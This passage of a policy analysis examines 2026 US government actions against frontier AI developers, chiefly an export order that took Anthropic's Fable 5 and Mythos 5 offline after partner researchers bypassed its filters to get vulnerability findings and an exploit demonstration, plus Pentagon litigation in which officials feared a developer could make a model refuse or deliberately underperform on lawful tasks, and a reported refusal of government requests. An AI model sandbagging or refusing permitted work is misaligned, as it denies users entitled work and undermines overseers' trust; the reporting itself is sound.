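Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington that weekend, but by the following Tuesday the talks were deadlocked. On June 26, Lutnick eased the order. A second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and to its own foreign staff. The list contained more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). Fable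 5 stayed offline until Lutnick lifted the whole order on June 30, after 18 days. Anthropic restored public access on July 1.

### The law behind the letter

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls exports of sensitive goods, software and technology, usually through public rules. It can act faster by privately sending a single company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that Commerce has regularly sent such letters to chip companies, usually about sales to particular customers in China, but a letter covering every foreigner in the world was unprecedented.

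Lutnick cited two provisions, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out:

- **15 C.F.R. § 744.22** lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military-intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.
- **50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1)**, part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.

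The first is a poor basis for a worldwide ban. Mayer Brown, a law firm, accepts that hostile intelligence services might well want these models, but finds no precedent for using that risk to restrict people from every country. The second raises a procedural question. Four members of Congress, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether he had followed the interagency and public notice process that they say § 4817(b)(2) requires (Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026)). S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that none was required.

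Both provisions concern exports, so Commerce also had to treat the use of a hosted model as an export. Three things would have to be true:

1. The model is an item that the export regulations cover.
2. Answering a foreigner's prompt sends or "releases" that item to the foreigner.
3. No exception applies.

The regulations cover "technology", which they define as information required to develop, produce or use another item. A model's weights probably qualify. In January 2025 the Biden administration wrote a rule to control the export of weights, but the Trump administration announced that May that it would rescind the rule. According to Mayer Brown, Commerce had never before treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. Lutnick also did not identify any item that these models were needed to develop or use.

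The second condition is the hardest to meet. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. If an engineer in California gives controlled chip designs to a Chinese colleague there, the law treats the designs as exported to China. But someone who uses Fable 5 sends requests over the internet and gets answers back, without ever receiving the model's weights or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat this as a release, since BIS said in 2016 that merely potential access to a technology is not a release.

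BIS had also told companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting customers use software remotely was not an export, and those opinions are still on its website. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that BIS does not yet have that authority. The bill is some evidence for this reading, but one chamber's vote cannot settle what an existing law means.

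Commerce could reply in two ways. First, it could argue that access to a model might amount to handing over the technology, because a foreign company could ask the model a huge number of questions and train its own model on the answers (called distillation). Harvard Law Review responds that engineers can sometimes work out ordinary software's source code from the version that computers run, yet the deemed-export rule expressly excludes that version.

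The other reply, which Rozenshtein (2026) suggests in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, is that a model's answer could itself be controlled technology if it contained information needed for a cyberattack. This theory fits the danger much better, but Lutnick restricted the models as a whole, so Anthropic would have needed a licence even to let a Canadian ask for a recipe. To justify that, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not be trusted to stop the dangerous answers, which the two sides disputed.

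Commerce's authority was clearest over foreign employees who worked directly with the weights. But Rozenshtein points out that some of them might have been the people Anthropic needed to fix the problem.

Even if access is an export, it might be exempt because the regulations do not cover software that has already been widely disseminated (§ 734.7). Access to Fable 5 was an export only if using the model releases it, and in that case Anthropic had arguably released it to a huge number of people before the order arrived. The argument is weaker for Mythos 5, which only selected partners could use. A separate law on economic sanctions also protects "informational materials", but Lutnick had not relied on it.

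Rozenshtein thought the order's legal basis was plausible, but he wrote on June 15, before the letter became public. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky legal ground" because Lutnick was relying on powers never designed for publicly accessible AI systems.

One customer, Legion LegalTech, sued on June 23 after its developers in Canada lost access to Fable 5. The company, which is based in San Jose, California, and makes software for lawyers, called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). In *Legion LegalTech v. United States*, it asked a federal judge in Washington to cancel the order, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its powers. Legion dropped the case after access returned, as Spencer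 Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* reports, so no judge ruled on whether the order was legal.

### Two accounts of the jailbreak

The government never published its reasons. Its account comes mostly from unnamed officials and from David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, whose June 13 post is covered in Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026) gives an official's version and denials from a source close to Anthropic, and the two accounts differ on nearly every important point.

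| | Officials and Sacks | Anthropic and sources close to it |
|---|---|---|
| **The finding** | A trusted partner got past the guardrails separating Fable 5 from Mythos's full hacking abilities | A tester exposed a few minor flaws that other public models could also find |
| **The request** | Fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model | Withdraw the model within 90 minutes, with no details of the problem |
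| **The reply** | Amodei refused, and the company brushed off the concern | The company never refused to fix anything, and its executives were in touch within 15 minutes |
| **The order** | A reluctant step after that refusal | A disproportionate response, probably due to a misunderstanding |

Anthropic has published much more evidence about the finding itself. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit demonstration.

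These results come from a company with a lot of money at stake, but other researchers who have the report could repeat the tests. The government has published no tests that contradict Anthropic's. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read the research at Anthropic's request, concluded that the export controls harmed American cybersecurity, according to CEPA.

Still, Anthropic's tests cover only what Amazon demonstrated, and Sacks was worried about what else the bypass might unlock. Anthropic had deliberately set Fable 5's filters to block many requests that were probably harmless, as a safety margin, and it says the bypass unlocked only requests within that margin. Officials told Fox Business that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the model's full hacking abilities. That would be far more serious, but the officials have not released a demonstration of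 it.

The dispute over Anthropic's reply is partly about wording, because refusing to withdraw a model is different from refusing to fix it. Amodei probably did refuse to withdraw Fable 5, since Bove cites a Politico report that he resisted requests to take it off the market voluntarily. It is much less clear that he refused to fix it. Security experts told The Irish Times (*Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models*, 2026) that fixing the jailbreak would take weeks and that new problems might still emerge. If they were right, nobody could have met a 90-minute deadline to fix it, and Anthropic's only real choice was whether to withdraw the model.

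Officials may also have had other motives. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reports a suspicion that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic says the White House did not raise this when they discussed the jailbreak. Herrera and Nolan relay a Washington Post report that Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to a list of 111 Mythos users that the government had approved, including a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of links to China. The National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. In Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), an official said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences.

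Each of these motives would require a different remedy. A better filter would address the jailbreak but would not remove a Chinese group that already had Mythos. Stricter vetting of Mythos partners might address that group without taking Fable 5 from anyone. If the government needed time to protect its own computers, nothing Anthropic did to its models could have ended the restriction sooner. Because Lutnick gave no reason, Anthropic had to negotiate to find out what would satisfy him.

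### What changed before the order ended

Anthropic trained a new filter to block the behaviour that Amazon had reported. The company says the filter blocks that technique in more than 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. The figure does not measure how well Fable 5 resists other jailbreaks.

The new filter also wrongly blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic doesn't say how many, but even a small increase could affect a lot of people. If programmers sent Fable 5 ten million requests a day and the filter wrongly blocked an extra 0.5%, that would be 50,000 more wrongly blocked requests a day. Anthropic passes blocked requests to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, so users still get an answer.

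According to Anthropic, researchers at CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This is awkward for the government because Kessler told Congress in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks, and he named CAISI as the office responsible for such assessments. Strong safeguards can still have one serious hole, so CAISI's opinion does not prove that the order was unjustified. But if CAISI found such a hole before June 12, the government has not published the finding.

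Anthropic also made broader commitments. It promised to:

- give government testers earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards
- tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse
- provide staff and computing power for joint security research
- work with the government and other developers on a common voluntary standard, alongside a separate industry effort to score how severe a jailbreak is

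Lutnick's June 30 letter, which Reuters saw, tied the lifting of the order to similar promises, including cooperation on future models. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that he could reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic broke its promises or circumstances changed. An order that began with one jailbreak had led to a continuing arrangement that covered future models. Supporters of closer oversight may welcome that, but no legislature had voted for it, and Anthropic agreed to it while its best products were offline.

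### What the shutdown cost, and whom

Anthropic said it had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people, and all of them lost access. Most could switch to another Anthropic model or to a competitor's, so the order was probably an inconvenience for many of them. It was worse for companies like Legion that had built a product around Fable 5.

Security teams complained the loudest. Anthropic had opened Mythos to more than 150 organisations earlier in June, and many were using it to find flaws in their own software. On June 14, more than a hundred technology and security executives, from companies including Google, Adobe and Zoom, told Lutnick that he had "taken the best models away from defenders" (Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026)). Camille Stewart Gloster, a former White House cybersecurity official, said the restriction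 gave companies less time to prepare before attackers made full use of frontier AI.

How much damage this did is harder to establish. The executives did not count the flaws that went unrepaired, and open-source projects already had a backlog of flaws to patch. The benefits are just as uncertain. Anyone who wanted to misuse Fable 5 could not use it for 18 days, but if Anthropic's tests are right, they could have done the same things with other models. Anthropic said on June 12 that nobody had shown it a jailbreak of Fable 5 that led to a harmful result.

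The order also interrupted safety work at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, which lost access to the two models while evaluating them. The European Commission warned that the controls "should not be discriminatory", according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Bruno Retailleau, a candidate for the French presidency, said that a country dependent on others for technology "can be unplugged overnight" (Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*).

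Some European lawmakers called the US government's power to cut off access a "kill switch" and argued that the EU needed its own AI. If the EU builds it, future US shutdown orders will protect fewer people, because more of the world will use models that the US government cannot shut down.

### Notice, evidence and appeal

An emergency can justify very short notice. If Fable 5 had been giving strangers the hacking abilities of Mythos, waiting a week for a hearing could have been disastrous. But even then officials could have told Anthropic what the danger was. By Anthropic's account, they gave only verbal evidence, and the letter contained no specifics. Anthropic had also submitted to tests before the launch and still received a sudden order, which gives other developers less reason to volunteer for testing.

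Lutnick did not say how dangerous a model must be before the government withdraws it. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) describes two possible standards. The government could withdraw a model only if it adds much to what an adversary can already do with other tools, in which case Anthropic's comparison with other models would be a strong defence. Or it could withdraw any model that has a dangerous ability, which would make the comparison irrelevant and allow action against nearly any frontier model. Anthropic warned that if officials treated every narrow jailbreak this way, they would "essentially halt all new model deployments for all frontier model providers".

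Hoefer also makes the best argument for the stricter standard. Nobody can take back a dangerous ability once it has spread, so a government that waits for proof may act too late. This argument is stronger for open-weight models than for a hosted one like Fable 5, although distillation might let others copy some of Fable 5's abilities.

The order does very badly on published evidence. The public learned the wording of the letter only because Bloomberg obtained and published it on June 16. The four members of Congress had to request the technical evaluations behind the order and ask whether officials had tested other companies' models the same way. Some of the evidence may have been too sensitive to publish, but the members had offered to hold a classified meeting.

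The order's scope was also hard to justify. It applied equally to a Canadian programmer at a law-software company and a Russian spy. The jailbreak does not explain why the order covered Mythos 5, because Mythos users already had permission to use the hacking abilities that Fable 5's filters blocked. Concern about who had access to Mythos would better explain its inclusion, and would also explain why Lutnick let Mythos, the less restricted model, return first, to organisations he had approved. However, the order did not cover any of Anthropic's older models.

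Eighteen days is fairly short, but no rule required the order to end that soon. It had no expiry date, so Lutnick never had to justify renewing it, and it ended when he was satisfied. Anthropic could apply for a licence, but only to the department that had imposed the restriction. The members of Congress asked what criteria Commerce would use to grant one and who could decide to restore access.

The only independent appeal was to a court, and it was too slow to affect the order. Legion sued 11 days after the order was issued, and Lutnick lifted the order a week later. Anthropic did not join the suit and, when reporters asked about it, pointed to an earlier statement thanking the administration for its "ongoing partnership". Anthropic was willing to fight the government in court, as it was suing the Pentagon over a separate sanction at the time. But it needed Lutnick's goodwill to get its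 models back quickly, and a lawsuit could have put that at risk. Diana Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said the case was about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". The case ended without a ruling, so an agency could try to do the same again.

### What each side can fairly claim

Supporters of a shutdown power can say that it works quickly. Two hosted models were offline worldwide less than five hours after Lutnick's letter arrived, and that speed would be valuable in a real catastrophe. They can also argue that most of the order's faults were procedural and that a good law could correct them. Anthropic took this view on the day the models went offline, repeating that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Supporters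 cannot fairly claim that the order averted a disaster, because the public evidence suggests that the finding was minor.

Opponents have good evidence that officials can act too hastily. Officials took a widely used model away from everyone because of results that weaker models could apparently reproduce, and they never published their evidence. The evidence that they acted to punish Anthropic is weaker. The administration had been in a bitter dispute with the company for months, and Rozenshtein notes that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order. But Sacks denied any connection, the warning came from Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, and the government also asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model. Officials who were sincerely alarmed might have done the same. A law that required them to state their reasons would have made their motives easier to judge.

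Those who prefer oversight without a power to stop models can point out that Amazon's researchers, not the government, discovered the jailbreak, and that Amazon reported it to Anthropic without being legally required to. But Anthropic announced its new filter only after the order. It may have been right that the finding did not need an urgent fix, or it may have needed the pressure. People who trust developers' own judgement face the same uncertainty. Anthropic was probably right about this jailbreak, but it would have lost customers by admitting a mistake, so officials had some reason not to take its word.

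An independent test could have settled much of the argument. By the evening of June 12, Anthropic had checked that other public models could do what Amazon had shown. CAISI could have made the same comparison within days, and the government could have limited any emergency suspension to the time the test took.

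## Government control without a dedicated law

By early December 2026, Congress had passed no law letting the government block an AI model, but federal officials had spent much of the year delaying, restricting and penalising frontier developers by other means. Some of these means were legal powers that Congress had created for other purposes, such as the export controls behind the June 12 order against Anthropic. Others were requests that a company could legally refuse, though refusing might hurt its business.

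### A voluntary review before release

On June 2, President Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to let the government examine their most capable models up to 30 days before release (Washington Examiner, *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access*, 2026). The National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, would run classified benchmarks on the models, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026). Agencies had until August 1 to design the voluntary framework (Rubin, Gass and colleagues, 2026).

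Trump's executive order imposes no mandatory licensing, pre-clearance or permitting (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). An earlier draft would have given officials 90 days, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. Trump called off a planned signing in May because he did not want to "get in the way of" America's lead over China, PBS reports.

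A president can use an executive order to direct federal agencies, but cannot create new duties for private companies without authority from Congress. A developer that skipped the review would therefore not be breaking the law. The law firm Steptoe points out that developers still have incentives to take part, and that the order never defines the "covered frontier models" it applies to. As a result, a developer might not know whether officials expected it to volunteer.

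The public knows little about how the reviews have worked since. The fullest account, *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than outsiders realised and occasionally slows them. It also reports that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models", and it compares the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime". It does not name the models or the legal authority officials used.

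VandeHei approves of this, partly because he thinks the NSA is the only federal agency with the skill and staff to test top models properly. That is a good reason to involve the NSA, but it doesn't explain why the results must be so secret that a developer cannot find out whether officials treated its rivals the same way.

### The request that OpenAI limit GPT-5.6

In late June, two White House offices asked OpenAI to offer its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI and the administration both considered GPT-5.6 "on par" with Anthropic's Mythos, according to a CNN story that Hiru News republished.

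OpenAI agreed. It started with 20 partners, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that the government was approving access "customer by customer" (Quartz (2026)). *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them* reports that OpenAI's executives could not give details of how the White House chose customers. A company that officials left out would have had no published standard to meet and no obvious place to appeal.

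The Information reports that Altman told staff complying was the best way to release the model widely as soon as possible. The administration lifted the limits in early July, after technical testing and talks with the company, and OpenAI scheduled the public launch for July 9 (Holmberg, 2026, *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*). Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) reports that a White House official then denied having given OpenAI a "green light", saying the company did not need one. It also reports OpenAI's complaint that a staggered release was not its preferred approach.

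The official was right about the law, since no statute required OpenAI to wait. But Commerce had taken two of Anthropic's models offline less than two weeks before the request, and OpenAI could reasonably have feared the same treatment, whether or not anyone at the White House mentioned it. The request kept GPT-5.6 from the general public for about two weeks, almost as long as the export order kept Fable 5 offline. Because it was only a request, there was no order for anyone to challenge in court.

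A staged release is a fairly mild precaution, and Anthropic had chosen one for Mythos Preview without being asked. The way officials obtained the staged release is more of a problem. David Sacks, who had defended the action against Anthropic, objected to restricting access to the best American models. He warned that the country would abandon its pro-innovation strategy "at our peril", according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026).

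### The December 31 deadline for safety auditors

On September 29, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed the Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Trump then created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to put the accord into practice. It began work in October by telling developers to report incidents and warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

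The accord originally had no deadlines. On December 3, the task force and the companies agreed that each company would set up an internal safety team and hire an outside auditor by December 31. Ifeng, a Chinese news site, also reports that each company must form an independent committee by January 31, 2027, to review whether the company is keeping its promises.

The deadline has no legal force of its own. A Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) calls the accord "nonbinding", and *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) notes that it has no penalties for missing a date. A company that signed the accord but had no auditor on January 1 would have broken a promise to the president, and developers that never signed made no such promise.

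The promise might still matter indirectly. If a company told customers that an independent auditor was checking its models when none was, a state could sue it for deception, much as California accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safeguards. Officials could also consider a broken promise when deciding whom to buy from or whose exports to restrict. But according to Ifeng, the signatories had not yet fully defined which "key areas" the new controls should monitor, so a company could hire an auditor by the deadline and give it very little to check.

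### The request to pause research on codes

In early December, the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps online messages and payments secret. According to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026), the agency wanted any further work confined to a small team that would coordinate closely with it. VandeHei says the companies had told the government about unexpectedly fast progress, and that intelligence officials feared China might steal the work. He could not establish whether every company stopped.

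Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI answered in a joint statement on December 5. They said their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, had promptly told the government, and had consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when". They also said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect newer standards designed to resist quantum computers. The companies have restricted access to the findings and will not publish their methods, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found* (2026). They announced no pause and defended testing models for such abilities, arguing that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act.

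Three days later, the NSA disputed the reports that it had asked for a pause, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026). The public therefore cannot be sure what the agency asked for or whether the companies felt free to refuse. If the reports are right, the request went further than a power to block releases would, because it concerned research inside the companies. There is a good reason for secrecy, since nobody can take back a published code-breaking method. But a pause at two companies would protect the codes only until someone else found the same weaknesses, and the joint statement points out that "American labs are not the only research labs".

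### How the Pentagon came to call Anthropic a risk

All these measures depended on companies' cooperation. The Pentagon acted against Anthropic when the company refused to cooperate, and this case is the main evidence on whether officials use broad security powers to punish a developer.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's contract terms allowed many military uses, including offensive cyber operations, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025, the Pentagon asked for a new term allowing "all lawful uses". According to the undisputed facts in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons,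 and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law had not anticipated. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he said, the Pentagon would label it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next day, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that defence contractors could not do any business with the company, even on work unrelated to the military.

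Hegseth made a formal determination on March 3. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the Pentagon then ordered Anthropic's products removed from its systems within 180 days. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that the Pentagon also cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and barred other contractors from using the company as a subcontractor. Anthropic told the court that cancelled contracts could cost it hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. The designation penalized Anthropic but did not stop the public from using Claude.

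The government's reasons deserve to be taken seriously. Anthropic, a private company, had claimed a say over lawful military operations, and Hegseth told it that other suppliers would never hold "veto power" over his department. A model is also harder to inspect than a tank. A developer that disapproved of a mission could train the next version to refuse or to perform badly, and soldiers might discover this only in combat. Officials pointed to a 2025 incident in which Claude had refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, argues that the military cannot plan around a vendor that "reserves control over lawful military uses".

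Anthropic replied that its restrictions were only written terms, and that it could neither enforce them through the software nor see how the Pentagon used Claude. The health agency had been using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic had worked with the government to fix the problem. Before the dispute, the Pentagon had also given the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, with the same two restrictions in force.

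### Two courts, two statutes

Hegseth relied on two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. It filed both cases on March 9.

| | California case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| **Statute** | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of a 2018 law on supply chain security |
| **Who must pose the risk** | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| **Early ruling** | March 26: the judge blocks the government's measures for the time being | April 8: the court refuses to suspend the designation |
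| **Main ruling** | August 27: the government acted unlawfully | September 25: the designation is lawful, by two votes to one |

In April, the Washington judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having courts manage the Pentagon's AI supply "during an active military conflict". They thought the balance favoured the government, as the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation* reports, but agreed to decide the case quickly.

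In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled in August that the measures violated the First Amendment because they were retaliation against Anthropic for its speech. She also found that officials had not given the company a fair chance to respond beforehand, and that it did not meet the statute's definition of a supply chain risk. The government's whole justification was a four-page memorandum, written after two of the three actions she was reviewing. The memorandum relied on the claim that Anthropic had secret access to Claude inside military systems, which the government later stopped pressing. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect, but argued that it could not trust Anthropic, partly because of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

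Lin thought the officials' conduct contradicted their fears. Days before Hegseth called Anthropic a threat, he had proposed using a law that would treat it as essential to national security. Immediately after he called it a threat, the Pentagon was still negotiating a contract with Anthropic and told the company that the two sides were "very close". Lin accepted that the Pentagon could choose its suppliers, but wrote that national security is "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics".

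The appeals court in Washington disagreed in September. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop the model from doing work the Pentagon considered authorised and necessary (Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The court also rejected Anthropic's constitutional claims. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

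The different statutes explain part of the disagreement. One refers to an adversary, a term that is hard to apply to a loyal American company, while the other refers to "any person", which includes such a company. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the Washington court relied on a dictionary for key parts of its reading, even though Congress's own words pointed to a narrower set of threats. The statutes do not explain why only one court found a First Amendment violation. Lin was reviewing broader measures, including the ban on contractors' unrelated business, which were easier to see as punishment.

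On October 13, Anthropic asked the full Washington court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) summarises its argument that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of a bad motive, and that Hegseth skipped the notice Congress required. In November, with the case still open, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to rehear it, because it had reversed rulings favouring the executive in three major cases since 2018. At the end of November, the Pentagon could keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work, while Lin's ruling remained in force against the wider measures.

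The evidence of retaliation is strong for those wider measures. A general who distrusts Claude has a good reason not to use it, but no obvious reason to care whether an army boot supplier uses it to write advertisements. The narrower decision to remove Claude from military systems is harder to judge. Two judges found the security reason sufficient, and any customer may leave a supplier whose terms it dislikes. But if the Pentagon had only wanted to stop using Claude, it could have accepted Amodei's offer to help it switch.

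This was one dispute between one administration and one company, and it concerned government purchasing. It still shows that officials can apply a vaguely worded security power to a domestic critic, and that a court may uphold part of what they do.

### When a request becomes coercion

Officials may try to persuade a company to do something, but the First Amendment bars them from threatening it to suppress speech, even if they never issue a formal order.

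The Supreme Court established this in *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). Rhode Island had created a commission to protect young people from unsuitable books. The commission could not ban books or prosecute anyone, but it sent distributors lists of titles it found objectionable, thanked them in advance for their cooperation, and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. One distributor, whom police officers visited to ask what he had done about the list, stopped selling the books. The state argued that the lists were only advice, which he was free to ignore, but the Court held that the commission's "thinly veiled threats" amounted to unconstitutional censorship.

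In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Court applied the same principle to a regulator. The National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun-rights group, alleged that Maria Vullo, who supervised insurers and banks in New York, had told executives at the insurance market Lloyd's that she would overlook some of their violations if they stopped insuring gun groups. The Court unanimously allowed the NRA's claim to proceed. The question, it said, was whether someone could reasonably understand the official's conduct, in context, as a threat of government action meant to punish or suppress speech. Courts usually consider four things:

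- the official's words and tone
- whether the official has power over the recipient
- whether the recipient understood the message as a threat
- whether the official mentioned bad consequences for refusing

The GPT-5.6 request would probably survive this test. The June export order might have made the request look threatening, but the White House seems to have been worried about hacking rather than anyone's opinions. OpenAI would first have to persuade a court that releasing a model is speech, which is an unsettled question. A demand to stop publishing cryptography research would be easier to challenge, because a research paper is clearly speech. But no report describes a threat behind the NSA's alleged request, and the companies say they are cooperating with the government.

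Hegseth's ultimatum looks much more like coercion. He stated the penalty in advance, he had the power to impose it, and Anthropic had been criticising his policy in public. His order to contractors also resembles what Vullo allegedly did, because it pressured a company by threatening the businesses that deal with it.

Even a good legal claim may never reach a judge. The distributor in *Bantam Books* gave in, and the publishers sued instead. A developer's customers could also try to sue, but *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) makes that difficult. Social media users claimed that officials had pressured platforms to remove their posts, and the Supreme Court dismissed the claim because they could not show that the pressure, rather than the platforms' own policies, had caused the removals. A customer who lost access to GPT-5.6 would face the same problem if OpenAI said it had agreed with the precaution.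 Officials also risk little personally. In 2025, an appeals court held Vullo immune from damages because the law had not been clear enough when she acted.

### Would a new law confine this power or entrench it?

Londoño concludes that a law would be better than improvised controls. Hashim and colleagues describe the licensing system in one bill, the MONITOR Act, as "in effect formalizing the Trump administration's current approach." VandeHei's account strengthens the case for a law, because companies can hardly contest rejections that the public never hears about.

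Opponents can argue from the same events that this control is weak. The June 2 order is voluntary, the accord has no penalties, and the White House says OpenAI did not need permission. Lin struck down much of the action against Anthropic. A company willing to fight can therefore still resist, and a later president could drop the arrangement. A statute would remove that weakness by giving officials authority that judges would have to respect.

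The litigation over Anthropic suggests that the wording of a statute matters more than whether one exists. In the same dispute, the company won under a law about adversaries but lost under one that covers any person. Different judges heard the two cases, so the wording may not fully explain the difference. But Katsas could not have upheld the designation without a statute broad enough to cover a company that had shown no wish to sabotage anything. A new law that let officials stop any model posing an "unacceptable risk" would risk the same result.

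The opponents are right that a vague law would be worse than none, because it would turn requests that companies can refuse into orders that courts would probably uphold. Supporters have the better argument when the law is narrow, provided that Congress also restricts the use of export controls and the supply chain laws. Congress can't stop officials from calling a company with an informal request, but it could require them to record every request to delay or restrict a model and report it to a congressional committee, in secret where necessary. Somebody outside the administration could then see whether officials were treating all developers alike.

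## Can a regulator tell a dangerous model from a safe one?

Even under a narrow law, someone has to decide whether a particular model is dangerous. Government testers can already show that a model has certain dangerous abilities, especially in hacking, but they can't show that it has none. They find it hardest to predict what a model will do unsupervised. Regulators who waited for certainty would never act, so they also need a way to decide how much doubt to accept.

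### What a model can do

The cheapest tests are sets of questions or puzzles that a computer can mark. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has more than 280 open-ended questions in each of biology and chemistry, and compares models' scores with those of people with doctorates. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, the experts scored about 38% in biology and the best models scored far higher. The Decoder reports that AISI also has 95 "capture the flag" exercises for hacking, in which a model typically has to break into a practice system and find a hidden piece of text.

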